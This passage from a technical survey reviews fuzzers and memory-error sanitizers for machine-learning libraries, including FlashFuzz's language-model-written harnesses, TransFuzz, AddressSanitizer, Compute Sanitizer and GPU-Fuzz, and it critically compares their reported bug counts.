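Most of the fuzzers described so far build arguments from types or rules, and don't use coverage guidance to decide which inputs to keep. Coverage guidance has found many bugs in operating systems, compilers and network protocols, but researchers disagree about its value for machine-learning libraries. Researchers who fuzzed image-recognition programs in 2017 doubted it would help, because almost every image takes the same path through a classifier. IvySyn, which has no coverage guidance, later found more crashes than the coverage-guided Atheris. In September 2025, Qin and colleagues reported that libFuzzer, which is coverage-guided, found more crashes than three specialised fuzzers once each function had a good harness. This result is compatible with the 2017 doubts, because image-recognition programs and individual library functions are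 very different targets.

### Why a classifier gives a fuzzer little feedback

A classifier usually runs its layers in a fixed order. The surrounding software first scales every photograph to a standard size, so the first layer always receives a tensor of the same shape and data type. Each layer loops over its input, multiplying and adding. Pixel values do not change the number of iterations, and hardly any branch depends on them. The first image therefore covers nearly all the code that any image will. A coverage-guided fuzzer discards almost every later image, which leaves it testing at random while still incurring the overhead of recording coverage.

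A fuzzer gets much more coverage feedback from a single library function if it controls all the function's arguments. The data type determines which version of a loop runs, the number of dimensions affects how the kernel finds each element, and options such as padding often have their own branches. Changing one of these can make the function run code that no earlier input reached. The LLVM documentation for libFuzzer also recommends narrow targets, such as splitting a program that parses several data formats into one target per format.

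The fuzzer still has to get past the argument checks. Kim and colleagues ran libFuzzer on 661 PyTorch functions for 20 minutes each, and it covered far fewer branches than their own tool, PathFinder. They explain that coverage feedback is useful only when a mutation reaches a new path. If a thousand mutations fail the same shape check, coverage doesn't show which one came closest to passing. Qin and colleagues got the opposite result with harnesses that build compatible shapes before calling the function. The harnesses probably explain much of the difference, although neither group tested that directly.

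Even with a good harness, a fuzzer can miss memory errors triggered by particular input values that don't change which code runs. In TensorFlow's EditDistance, the kernel checked only that a position was below the number of elements, which was 20 in the earlier example. Positions 13 and −10 both pass that check and take the same branch. A fuzzer guided only by coverage that had already tried 13 would discard −10 unless the bad write crashed the program or a sanitizer reported it.

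The shape of a test input can strongly affect whether it reveals a bug in a GPU kernel. Some kernels process a row in fixed-size blocks and need a mask to exclude the unused positions in the last block. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, planted bugs in ten kernels, including faulty masks in two that compute softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 revealed neither mask bug in eight runs. Lengths of 1, 3 and 7 revealed one in all eight runs and the other in five.

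These were artificial bugs that produced wrong answers, so the detection rates may not apply to real memory errors. Sarkar also argues that coverage-guided work focuses on covering many functions and neglects the range of inputs to each operator. That is a little unfair to Qin and colleagues, who measured branches inside the kernels. But a branch count doesn't necessarily distinguish a row of length 3 from one of length 256, and in the softmax kernels that difference determined whether testing found the bug.

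### How FlashFuzz writes a harness

Writing a separate harness for each of more than a thousand functions would take a very long time by hand. FlashFuzz, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, has a language model write them in C++. They used Claude Sonnet 4, and gave it a prompt with four parts:

- a template with the code that every harness needs, including the library's setup, the entry point that receives libFuzzer's bytes, and error handling
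- helper functions that turn bytes into a data type, a number of dimensions, a shape and finally a tensor
- the name and documentation of the function under test
- instructions for using these materials

The model can change the helper functions to suit the documentation. For example, the standard helper for TensorFlow chooses among 20 data types, but in the harness for arc cosine, the model limited the helper to the six types that the function accepts.

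FlashFuzz then compiles the harness and checks that it calls the right function. If either step fails, FlashFuzz adds a description of the problem to the prompt and asks the model to try again, until the harness passes or the attempts run out. This repair loop produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the failed harnesses didn't compile or link. Another 115 never called the intended function. Qin and colleagues sampled ten of these and found that the model had substituted a similar function in all ten.

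The generated code also makes arguments match where they have to. In TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, the filter's third dimension must equal the input's last dimension, so the FlashFuzz harness copies that length from the input tensor to the filter. It also gives both tensors four dimensions and sets the first and last strides to 1, as the function requires. The fuzzer can then mutate the other bytes without breaking these rules.

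Like Centaur, FlashFuzz can overlook a missing length check, because a harness that always copies the length never tries two different lengths. FlashFuzz also drops inputs that raise an ordinary error, even if they reached new code, because such inputs are probably invalid.

### From bytes to a tensor

The earlier example of bytes becoming a tensor comes from the FlashFuzz harness for PyTorch's `fmod`. In Qin and colleagues' input, the first byte is 0x13, or 19 in decimal. The harness divides 19 by 12 and keeps the remainder (19 mod 12), which is 7, the number for float32. The second byte is 0x0A, or 10, and 10 mod 4 gives two dimensions. The harness takes the two lengths mod 16 to get the shape (3, 4), then reads 48 bytes of values, 4 bytes for each of the 12 elements.

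Small mutations now have large but orderly effects. If the first byte changes to 0x14, the data type becomes int8, and the harness reads 12 bytes of values rather than 48. If the second byte changes to 0x0B instead, the shape becomes (3, 4, 2), and the harness reads 96 bytes.

FlashFuzz limits each input to 128 bytes and fills any missing elements with 1. A float32 tensor of shape (15, 15) has 225 elements, but the data type and shape leave room for only 29 of them, so the other 196 are all 1. This keeps the fuzzer fast and suits bugs that depend on a shape, a data type or a few extreme numbers, but it works poorly for finding bugs that need a large array with varied contents.

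### Checking a crash from Python

FlashFuzz calls the library's C++ functions, so, like IvySyn, it can cause crashes that never happen from Python. Qin and colleagues therefore count a bug only if they can reproduce it through Python.

They do this partly by hand. First they rerun the harness on the saved bytes and compare the error message and stack trace, which is the list of functions running at the time of the crash. They then add code that prints the decoded arguments, and use a chatbot to help turn the C++ call into a Python script. Sometimes a person has to step in because the tensor is too large to give to the chatbot or the script is wrong. Each potential bug took 10 to 30 minutes.

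FlashFuzz also runs each function on the CPU and the GPU and compares the results. It reports a possible bug if the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance, or if only one device raises an error. This catches wrong results that don't crash the program, so many of the bugs FlashFuzz finds are unrelated to memory safety.

### FlashFuzz against three other fuzzers

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with ACETest, PathFinder and TitanFuzz, giving each tool 10 minutes per function. Each comparison used only the functions that both tools supported. They measured the share of valid inputs on PyTorch 2.2 and TensorFlow 2.16, and counted distinct crashes on PyTorch 2.7 and TensorFlow 2.19. Each cell below gives the other tool's result first and FlashFuzz's second.

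| FlashFuzz compared with | Valid inputs, PyTorch | Valid inputs, TensorFlow | Crashes, PyTorch | Crashes, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 53% / 66% | 39% / 95% | 0 / 5 | 3 / 21 |
| PathFinder | 62% / 63% | 18% / 95% | 0 / 5 | 5 / 16 |
| TitanFuzz | 61% / 66% | 54% / 92% | 1 / 17 | 13 / 25 |

FlashFuzz's lead is partly due to its speed. On the PyTorch functions that both tools covered, it generated 244 million inputs, while TitanFuzz generated 207,000. But speed doesn't explain its lead over ACETest on TensorFlow, because both tools generated about 39 million inputs there. FlashFuzz produced two and a half times as many valid inputs and found seven times as many crashes.

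The results for coverage are less clear. Qin and colleagues report that FlashFuzz's coverage was "101.13%-212.88% higher" than the other tools', which would be at least double. But they also describe its TensorFlow lead over TitanFuzz as marginal throughout, and over ACETest as marginal after three minutes. The percentages were probably meant as ratios, so 101.13% would mean that FlashFuzz covered about 1% more branches than the other tool.

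Qin and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by generating harnesses for 100 functions from each library without the documentation, without the helper functions, and without either.

| Prompt | PyTorch: valid | Branches | Crashes | TensorFlow: valid | Branches | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65% | 2,501 | 2 | 93% | 1,336 | 9 |
| No documentation | 34% | 1,985 | 2 | 61% | 593 | 9 |
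| No helper functions | 77% | 1,140 | 0 | 76% | 581 | 0 |
| Neither | 24% | 420 | 0 | 54% | 356 | 1 |

The share of valid inputs is by itself a poor measure of a fuzzer. The PyTorch harnesses without helper functions had the highest share, yet they covered less than half as many branches as the complete version and found no crashes. This may be because they made simpler calls, which pass the checks easily but exercise little of the kernel. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on PyTorch, where 97% of IvySyn's inputs were valid, compared with 49% of PathFinder's, but IvySyn covered only about half as many branches.

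Qin and colleagues never ran the same harnesses with coverage guidance switched off, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the guidance and how much from the harnesses and libFuzzer's speed. Their results are good evidence that a coverage-guided fuzzer can compete with specialised tools, but weaker evidence that coverage guidance is the reason.

### What the 42 bugs were

For the main search, Qin and colleagues fuzzed each of the 1,813 functions for eight hours, about 14,500 hours in total, using PyTorch 2.7 and TensorFlow 2.19, the latest versions at the time. They reported 47 bugs. Developers rejected four and identified one as a duplicate, leaving 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had confirmed 41 of these and fixed eight, seven of them in PyTorch.

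Only a minority of the 42 bugs look like memory errors. About a fifth were segmentation faults, the most likely candidates, and a similar number were arithmetic faults such as the one in `fmod`. The largest group was 14 inconsistencies between the CPU and the GPU. Qin and colleagues classified the bugs by symptom, so some of the segmentation faults may be null-pointer dereferences. A few of the inconsistencies could also come from memory errors, since a kernel that reads outside its buffer may return different values on different devices.

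One bug used up the computer's memory without corrupting any of it. PyTorch's `torch.combinations` lists the ways of choosing a given number of elements from a tensor. FlashFuzz asked for every combination of length 10, with repeats allowed, from 11 numbers. There are 184,756 of these. The native code first builds every ordered arrangement and then discards the ones it doesn't need, so it tries to store

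11¹⁰ = 25,937,424,601

arrangements, and the program hangs. On a shared server this could still be a serious problem, because one short request could stop the service for everyone.

Another case shows that the cause of a crash can be hard to identify. A TensorFlow function that updates a model's parameters crashed when its input tensors held numbers around 10³⁶, and Qin and colleagues attribute the crash to these large values. But according to the error message, the code asked for the second dimension of a tensor that had only one. In the script that reproduces the crash, the parameters have two dimensions and the gradient has one, so the mismatched shapes seem a likelier cause. Either way, an internal TensorFlow check stopped the program, and there is no sign of a bad memory access in the error message.

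### Test programs written by language models

FlashFuzz uses a language model to write one harness per function, then uses libFuzzer to generate the inputs. TitanFuzz instead uses language models to write the test programs. According to Qin and colleagues, the model Codex writes short programs that call a sequence of library functions. TitanFuzz then removes parts of these programs, and a second model, InCoder, fills the gaps. It repeats this process to evolve more programs.

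Testing a sequence of calls can reveal problems that testing one function at a time can't, such as when one function produces an unusual tensor and the next mishandles it. In the TensorFlow comparison, FlashFuzz missed 12 of the 13 crashes that TitanFuzz found, despite generating more than 500 times as many inputs, which is a good reason to use both methods. TitanFuzz might have done better with a stronger model, because Qin and colleagues had replaced its outdated original with a fairly small seven-billion-parameter one.

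FuzzGPT, from the same research group as TitanFuzz, is designed to generate more unusual programs. It gives a model past bug reports and pieces of code, and has it write or complete programs that resemble those that triggered earlier bugs. According to *Rise From The Ashes* (2026), it does this both by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on such examples and by putting examples in the prompt. FuzzGPT's developers report that it outperforms TitanFuzz, but Qin and colleagues couldn't include it in their comparison because it isn't publicly available.

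More recent work gives the model feedback from each round of tests. In FUEL, which *Rise From The Ashes* also describes, one language model summarises the results of earlier tests and a second uses the summary to write more varied ones. Like coverage guidance, this method uses the results of each run to guide the next, but it relies on a language model instead of random mutation to change the tests.

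### Transferring past bugs

Libraries contain many functions that do similar jobs, and programmers tend to make similar mistakes in them. A bug in one pooling function is therefore a reason to test the others, and perhaps their counterparts in other libraries.

Orion generates extreme inputs using fixed rules, which Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues derived from the causes of 376 vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow. IvySyn's pools of values also came from past bugs, but Orion particularly targets functions meant for a library's own developers. Orion's rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only causes that somebody has already noticed.

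FUTURE draws on past bugs in older libraries to find bugs in newer ones, which have few bug reports of their own. It uses language models and documentation to extract patterns from the past bugs, then writes tests for the new library. The FUTURE paper reports 148 bugs across 452 functions, and 10 of the bugs received CVEs.

TransFuzz looks mainly for what Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, call silent bugs, which are wrong results or other bad behaviour without a crash. These are not the same as silent corruption, because most of them don't involve a memory error. TransFuzz has five steps:

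1. A language model reads an old bug report and extracts the faulty function, the circumstances that trigger the bug and a way to recognise it.
2. TransFuzz searches for functions that do a similar job. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each function does.
3. The model writes a test for the new function, adapting both the trigger and the check.
4. TransFuzz runs the test.
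5. The model reviews the original report, the reason for the match and the test's output, and decides whether the result is really a bug.

One of the old bug reports concerned a PyTorch function that checks whether an Nvidia GPU supports a particular 16-bit number format. On a computer without a GPU it should return "false", but it raised an error. TransFuzz matched it with a function that makes the same check for another type of device. The function doesn't calculate anything on either a CPU or a GPU, so a test for a bug like this has to specify the correct answer rather than compare results from the two devices.

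Zhang and colleagues found 79 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which received CVEs. They found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch. TransFuzz found the other 23 bugs, all crashes in TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore library, using patterns from PyTorch's bug reports. Of the silent bugs, 74% had been in PyTorch for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96%.

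These results support the idea that similar functions share bugs, even across libraries. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that FuzzGPT wastes effort by choosing its target functions at random, and that both FuzzGPT and FUTURE tend to copy the trigger from a past bug report without adapting it to the new function. Their own tool competes with both, but copying does seem to be a real weakness for memory errors. An index just outside one function's buffer may be valid in another, so triggering the same mistake there would require a different index.

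### Fuzzing run by agents

FlashFuzz's repair loop stops once a harness compiles and calls the right function, even if the harness reaches little of the kernel. An agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, can keep working on the harness. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) describes agents that read a function's documentation and source code, write and compile a harness, run it, and use the coverage results to improve it. The harness records coverage only while the function under test runs, so the code that prepares the arguments doesn't inflate the result.

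Memory errors are much less of a concern in Java than in C++ because Java checks array accesses, but the same method could improve the FlashFuzz harnesses that had low coverage. *FuzzAgent* (2026) uses several agents to fuzz a library from end to end. If agents could also check crashes, which took 10 to 30 minutes each for FlashFuzz, a small team could investigate far more of them.

Other recent work continues the approaches from the previous section. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) compares equivalent functions in different libraries, and *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) uses language models to guide a fuzzer with documentation. PHOENIX, the tool in *Rise From The Ashes*, analyses PyTorch's code without running it, so it doesn't need a harness.

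### Why bug counts are hard to compare

Papers on fuzzing usually give the number of new bugs as their main result. The table lists what was counted for five tools and which code each one tested.

| Fuzzer | Libraries | What counted as a bug | New bugs | With CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | TensorFlow 2.6, PyTorch 1.11 | Vulnerabilities behind crashes reproduced from Python | 61 | 39 |
| ACETest | TensorFlow 2.9, PyTorch 1.13 | Crashes | 108 | 5 |
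| PathFinder | TensorFlow, PyTorch | Crashes | 59 | Not given |
| FlashFuzz | TensorFlow 2.19, PyTorch 2.7 | Crashes, hangs and CPU–GPU inconsistencies | 42 | Not given |
| TransFuzz | PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore | Crashes and silent bugs | 79 | 12 |

ACETest reported more than twice as many bugs as FlashFuzz, but it ran on much older versions of the libraries, before developers had fixed the bugs that it and later tools reported. When Qin and colleagues ran both on newer versions, FlashFuzz found more crashes. FUTURE's 148 bugs are even harder to compare, because it tested libraries that few people have fuzzed, which probably have more easy bugs left.

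The time allowed also affects the ranking. FlashFuzz had eight hours per function in its main search but 10 minutes in the comparison with other tools. Kim and colleagues planned to give each tool 20 minutes but extended the limit to an hour because no clear winner had emerged on TensorFlow. They also did not count the time that most of the other tools needed to collect examples or extract rules beforehand. That is reasonable for a long campaign, where preparation is a small part of the total, but in a short one it overstates how well those tools perform.

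Bug counts also depend on how crashes are grouped, since a single missing check in shared code can crash dozens of functions. Kim and colleagues treated two crashes as the same bug if the program had stopped in the same function, while Qin and colleagues compared stack traces and error messages by hand. Tools that look for wrong answers also need a rule for how wrong an answer has to be to count as a bug. In Sarkar's study, tests with extreme values caught almost every planted bug, but they also reported failures in 94% of the runs on correct kernels because the checker treated any output of "not a number" as an error, even when it was the right result for that input.

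Developers don't all apply the same standard when deciding which crashes deserve a CVE, so CVE counts aren't necessarily a better measure, even though they focus on security. IvySyn's bugs were also more likely to qualify because Christou was looking specifically for vulnerabilities.

A fairer test is to give several fuzzers the same set of known bugs. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023) collected 627 PyTorch and TensorFlow bugs from between 2020 and July 2022. They then ran FreeFuzz, DocTer and DeepRel on versions of the libraries that still contained the bugs. DeepRel extends FreeFuzz by trying one function's inputs on related functions. Of the 627 bugs, 257 were in functions that the fuzzers supported, and the three fuzzers together found only 22 of those.

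The benchmark includes bugs that cause wrong answers or slow code, which DocTer doesn't look for, so the result is weaker evidence about memory errors alone. It also predates most of the tools in this section. Still, all three fuzzers had looked successful when their developers counted new bugs, and that count didn't measure how many bugs they missed. Simple changes were enough to find some of them. When Shiri Harzevili and colleagues added a small generator of boundary values and library-specific data types, FreeFuzz and DeepRel each found 12 more bugs, and DocTer found 14 more.

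## Detecting memory errors on the CPU and the GPU

A fuzzer can trigger a memory error and still miss it, because many bad accesses don't crash the program. The processor controls access to memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and stops a program only when it touches a page it has no permission to use. A small buffer usually shares its page with other data from the same program. In the earlier EditDistance example, the kernel writes ten elements before the start of its buffer. If each element takes 4 bytes, the write lands 40 bytes before the buffer, almost certainly in memory that the program is allowed to change, so the program keeps running with a wrong value in its data.

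IvySyn found this bug with a huge negative index, which can push the write into memory the program isn't allowed to access. An index of −2 would probably have gone unnoticed. A crash can also come long after the error that caused it, for example when the program uses a pointer that an earlier write corrupted. The stack trace then lists functions that don't contain the bug.

### AddressSanitizer

AddressSanitizer, a tool from Google, catches invalid memory accesses on the CPU as they happen. A compiler adds a check before the program's reads and writes, and a library replaces the functions that allocate and free memory (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, *AddressSanitizer*).

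The checks rely on shadow memory, a table with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. Buffers normally start at a multiple of eight, so in each group of eight bytes the program may use all of them, none of them, or only the first few. The shadow byte records which of these applies:

- 0 means the program may use all eight bytes
- a number from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the start of the group
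- a negative number means it may use none, and the particular number gives the reason, such as that the program has freed the memory

To find the shadow byte for an address, the added code divides the address by eight, drops the remainder and adds a constant. Suppose a program allocates 13 bytes. The first eight get the shadow value 0, and the group containing the other five gets the value 5. A one-byte read at position 12, the last valid position, reads the fifth byte of the second group, which is allowed. A four-byte read from the same position extends to the eighth byte of that group, so AddressSanitizer reports an error and stops the program.

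Shadow memory alone would not catch an overflow from one buffer straight into the next, because both are valid memory. AddressSanitizer therefore surrounds each buffer with areas called redzones and marks them as forbidden. Redzones are 128 bytes long by default on the heap, where a program allocates memory as it runs. Global and stack variables get redzones too.

To catch a use-after-free, AddressSanitizer marks a freed buffer as forbidden and puts it in a queue called the quarantine, which holds 256 megabytes by default. The allocator can't reuse the buffer until it leaves the queue, so any access through an old pointer in the meantime causes an error. The error message shows where the bad access happened and where the program allocated and freed the buffer.

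Serebryany and colleagues found that, on average, AddressSanitizer made a standard set of benchmark programs run 73% slower and increased their total memory use to 3.37 times the original. Checking only writes reduced the slowdown to 26%. According to LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, programs typically take about twice as long to run. In *Tech-ASan*, Huafeng Li, Haoran Li and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the slowdown to constantly reading shadow memory. AddressSanitizer is still much faster than Valgrind, an older tool that checks programs without recompiling them, which made the same benchmarks run about 20 times slower. In its first ten months of use on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, AddressSanitizer found more than 300 bugs, including 210 uses of freed memory. Fuzzing was one of the two main sources of those reports.

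AddressSanitizer misses an access that jumps over the redzone into another valid buffer. The write 40 bytes before the EditDistance buffer would hit a 128-byte redzone, but a write 400 bytes before it might land in another tensor. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) cites a Microsoft report in which such jumps accounted for almost a third of memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Numerical libraries are especially prone to them because a kernel multiplies each index by the number of elements to skip, so a small indexing mistake moves the address a long way.

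AddressSanitizer can miss a use-after-free if the program has since freed enough memory to push the buffer out of the quarantine. The quarantine holds 256 megabytes by default, and a single large tensor in a machine-learning program can exceed that. Serebryany and colleagues also describe a rare miss, in which an unaligned access starts inside the buffer and runs past its end.

AddressSanitizer adds most of its checks at compile time, so a developer has to build PyTorch from source to test its kernels, and any closed-source library that PyTorch calls remains largely unchecked. The tool is practical for testing, and Christou used it to sort IvySyn's crashes. It is not practical for protecting users, since the LLVM project warns that its runtime library could make a released program less secure.

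### Why GPU code needs other tools

AddressSanitizer doesn't check memory accesses made by a GPU. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, explain that CUDA has no equivalent because Nvidia's compilers and GPU libraries are closed-source. (Both of them work at Nvidia.)

A kernel that adds two arrays shows how a memory error on the GPU can go unnoticed. Each GPU thread handles one element, and the program launches threads in blocks of 256. An array of 1,000 elements needs four blocks, which contain 1,024 threads, so each thread has to check that its number is below 1,000 before it does any work. The faulty kernel checks that the number is *at most* 1,000. The threads are numbered from 0, so thread 1,000 writes one element past the end of the array. This overflow is too small to cause a GPU fault, and the program appears to work.

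The bug disappears if the array has 1,024 elements, because the last thread is then number 1,023 and no thread writes past the end. Round row lengths similarly hid the faulty masks in Sarkar's softmax tests.

GPU memory is also more complicated than CPU memory. Tensors are stored in global memory, which every thread can access. Each block of threads has a small, fast area called shared memory, and each thread has local memory for its own variables. A checking tool has to track the bounds of buffers in all three, for thousands of threads at once.

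When a GPU detects an error, the program may not report it until a later, unrelated call, because the CPU normally launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish. The hardware's error report may also fail to identify the thread responsible.

### What Compute Sanitizer checks

Nvidia's answer is Compute Sanitizer, which adds checks to GPU machine code as the program runs. It needs no source code, so it can test closed-source libraries. The manual, Nvidia's *Compute Sanitizer*, describes four tools:

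- memcheck finds out-of-bounds accesses in global, shared and local memory, as well as misaligned ones, which start at an address the GPU doesn't allow for data of that size
- racecheck finds threads that use the same location in shared memory without a fixed order
- initcheck finds reads of memory that the program never filled in
- synccheck finds misuse of the instructions that make threads wait for each other

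For each bad access, memcheck reports the kernel, the thread, the address and the number of bytes. Buffers in global memory can lie directly next to each other, and memcheck misses an overflow from one into the next because the access looks valid. An option called padding leaves a gap after each buffer, which makes small overflows detectable but uses more GPU memory.

Padding doesn't help much with PyTorch's default GPU memory management. PyTorch requests large blocks and divides them among tensors itself, so there is no gap between two tensors in the same block. Developers can switch this off for testing, but PyTorch then runs somewhat slower.

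Ibn Ziad and colleagues wrote 56 small tests of GPU memory errors and ran them on a GPU with no added detection tool, with memcheck, and with their own tool, cuCatch. The table shows how many errors were detected in each setup.

| Type of error | Tests | GPU alone | memcheck | cuCatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds, global memory | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Out of bounds, local memory | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
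| Out of bounds, shared memory | 12 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Out of bounds within one allocation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of freed or expired memory | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Invalid or double free | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 56 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

The GPU alone detected none of the 44 out-of-bounds accesses. Memcheck missed most of those in local and shared memory, as well as those that jumped to a distant buffer in global memory, which AddressSanitizer would also miss. cuCatch's developers chose the tests, so the comparison may favor their tool, but that doesn't affect the result for the GPU alone. A fuzzer that relies on crashes to find memory errors in GPU code will miss most of them.

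Measurements of how much memcheck slows programs vary widely. Ibn Ziad and colleagues found cuCatch 63 times faster than memcheck on average, while cuCatch itself made programs only 19% slower, which implies that memcheck is extremely slow. Yet Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis report that memcheck reduced the speed of their fuzzer, cuFuzz, by only 39%. Racecheck reduced it by 66% and initcheck by 32%. The results probably differ because much of the first measurement covered only the time spent inside kernels, whereas cuFuzz runs whole programs, which spend a lot of time starting CUDA. Memcheck can now also add its checks at compile time, which Nvidia describes as much faster but which requires the source code.

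CuFuzz reduces the sanitizers' overhead by running them only on inputs that reached new code. This can miss an error that depends on a value rather than on which branch runs, as in EditDistance.

cuFuzz found 43 new bugs in 14 CUDA programs, 19 of them in Nvidia's commercial libraries. Only four were plain crashes. The others included 13 out-of-bounds accesses on the GPU, 12 reads of uninitialized GPU memory, and nine buffer overflows on the CPU. Developers had fixed 40 of the 43 bugs when the paper appeared.

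GPU checking may soon add much less overhead. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a sanitizer for ordinary Nvidia GPUs that stores each buffer's limits beside the buffer. It slowed 44 programs, including two Llama language models, by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. The project's website reports 100% accuracy, presumably only on the developers' own test programs.

### How GPU-Fuzz generates inputs

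Most of the fuzzers in the previous two sections look for crashes or wrong answers. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) looks specifically for memory errors in GPU kernels and runs every test under Compute Sanitizer.

GPU-Fuzz describes each operator with formulas that relate its arguments to the size of its output. For one dimension of a convolution, the main formula is

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1)/S + 1.

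H_in and H_out are the input and output heights, P is the number of rows of padding added to each edge, and K is the height of the filter. D, the dilation, is the spacing between the filter's rows, so the filter spans D(K − 1) + 1 rows of the input. S, the stride, is the number of rows the filter moves at each step. Subtracting the filter's span from the height of the padded input and dividing by the stride gives the number of steps, and the final 1 counts the starting position. If the division isn't exact, the libraries normally round down.

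In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the input height is 128, with one row of padding, a dilation of 1, a filter height of 5 and a stride of 1:

(128 + 2 × 1 − 1 × (5 − 1) − 1)/1 + 1 = 125 + 1 = 126.

The padded input has 130 rows and the filter spans 5, which leaves room for 125 steps and therefore 126 positions.

The fuzzer treats all of these quantities as unknowns. It adds further conditions, such as that the input must be larger than the filter, and passes everything to Z3, a widely used constraint solver. By default, Z3 tends to return the simplest solution, such as 0 for a number that has to be at least 0, and rarely returns one far from it.

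To get varied inputs, GPU-Fuzz adds constraints after each solution. If the first solution has a stride of 10 and a filter size of 3, GPU-Fuzz picks one argument at random, say the stride, and requires Z3 to find a solution where it isn't 10. The next step might exclude the current filter size, and the exclusions accumulate. ACETest also rules out earlier solutions, but it excludes only the full combination of values, so the next solution can differ in just one minor detail.

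GPU-Fuzz also uses a hash function, which scrambles the bits of a number, and requires the hash of the new stride to differ from the hash of 10. Li and colleagues argue that this keeps the solver away from similar values. It's not obvious why it would, because neighbouring numbers such as 10 and 11 have very different hashes, so the constraint doesn't rule out 11. The constraint may still help by changing the order in which Z3 searches, but Li and colleagues report no test without it.

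Each solution becomes a test for PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a machine-learning library from the Chinese company Baidu. The fuzzer translates the argument names, since the number of output channels is called `out_channels` in PyTorch but `filters` in TensorFlow.

Two of the developers wrote the formulas by hand from the documentation and checked each other's work, which took about a month. They produced 45 constraints for 13 operator models, far fewer than DocTer extracted automatically. Unlike DocTer's, these constraints describe how the arguments together determine the size of the output, which matters for finding memory errors. Their coverage is limited, since PyTorch alone has about 2,000 operators.

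### The bugs GPU-Fuzz found

Li and colleagues report 13 previously unknown bugs, 12 of which developers had confirmed or fixed. Seven were memory access violations, and five of those were silent, meaning the program neither crashed nor returned an error.

| Library | Bugs | Memory access violations | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.3.1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| TensorFlow 2.20.0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PaddlePaddle 2.6.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

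Four of the five silent bugs wrote to the wrong memory, in operators for pooling, padding and sparse matrix multiplication. The fifth, in a three-dimensional transposed convolution, only read from the wrong memory, so it could produce a wrong result but isn't silent corruption in the strict sense. The six bugs that weren't memory access violations were mostly invalid GPU launch settings or failed internal checks, which stopped the operation with an error.

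Many of the bugs involve enormous tensors. One test takes a small input of 40 × 40 × 40 numbers and asks PyTorch's adaptive average pooling for an output 67,108,607 columns wide. With 40 channels of one row each, the output has

40 × 67,108,607 = 2,684,344,280

elements. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Li and colleagues attribute the error to faulty boundary checks in the kernel, and an overflow of this kind may well be part of the reason. FlashFuzz could not have found it, because its harness capped each dimension at 15. The output also takes up more than 10 gigabytes, so the bug needs a GPU with plenty of memory. Li and colleagues used an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

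GPU-Fuzz found another bug in PyTorch's two-dimensional transposed convolution, an operator that typically enlarges its input. It set the stride to 200 in both directions, which is valid but unlikely to appear in a developer's tests. The CPU code calculated the number of output elements as a 64-bit integer, then copied it into a 32-bit one, which lost the upper half. The code used the truncated number to decide how many GPU threads to launch, and a thread wrote outside the buffer.

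Memcheck recorded the out-of-bounds write, so the write is not in doubt, but Li and colleagues' explanation of it is incomplete. They say that the program launched too few threads, which alone would leave part of the output blank rather than cause a write outside it. The reported address was before the nearest buffer, which suggests that an index inside the kernel had also overflowed and become negative. They also describe the bug as silent, yet their list of results shows this operator failing with an error from a GPU library.

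Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole neural networks to test the compilers that optimise them. Each tool ran on PyTorch five times, for four hours at a time. The averages were:

| | NNSmith | GPU-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 19,063 | 51,860 |
| Memory errors | 0 | 26 |
| Configuration errors | 0 | 80 |
| Inconsistent results | 293 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 3 | 0 |

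These are counts of failures, not distinct bugs. GPU-Fuzz averaged 106 failures per run, but its whole search across three libraries found only 13 bugs, so many of the failures must have had the same cause. About one test in 2,000 triggered a memory error. NNSmith's count of zero may be too low. Li and colleagues say that both tools ran in identical software environments, but not whether NNSmith's networks ran under Compute Sanitizer. Without it, a silent memory error would not have been counted. The comparison shows that the tools find different problems, which is unsurprising because they have different purposes.

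The PyTorch results also come from an old version, 2.3.1, which dates from mid-2024. Qin and colleagues had already tested version 2.7 by the time GPU-Fuzz appeared. PaddlePaddle 2.6.1 was old as well, while TensorFlow 2.20.0 was fairly recent. All five silent bugs were in PyTorch. They show that GPU kernels in a mature, heavily used library can overwrite memory without any visible sign, but they don't show that current versions contain the same bugs or that PyTorch is less safe than TensorFlow or PaddlePaddle.

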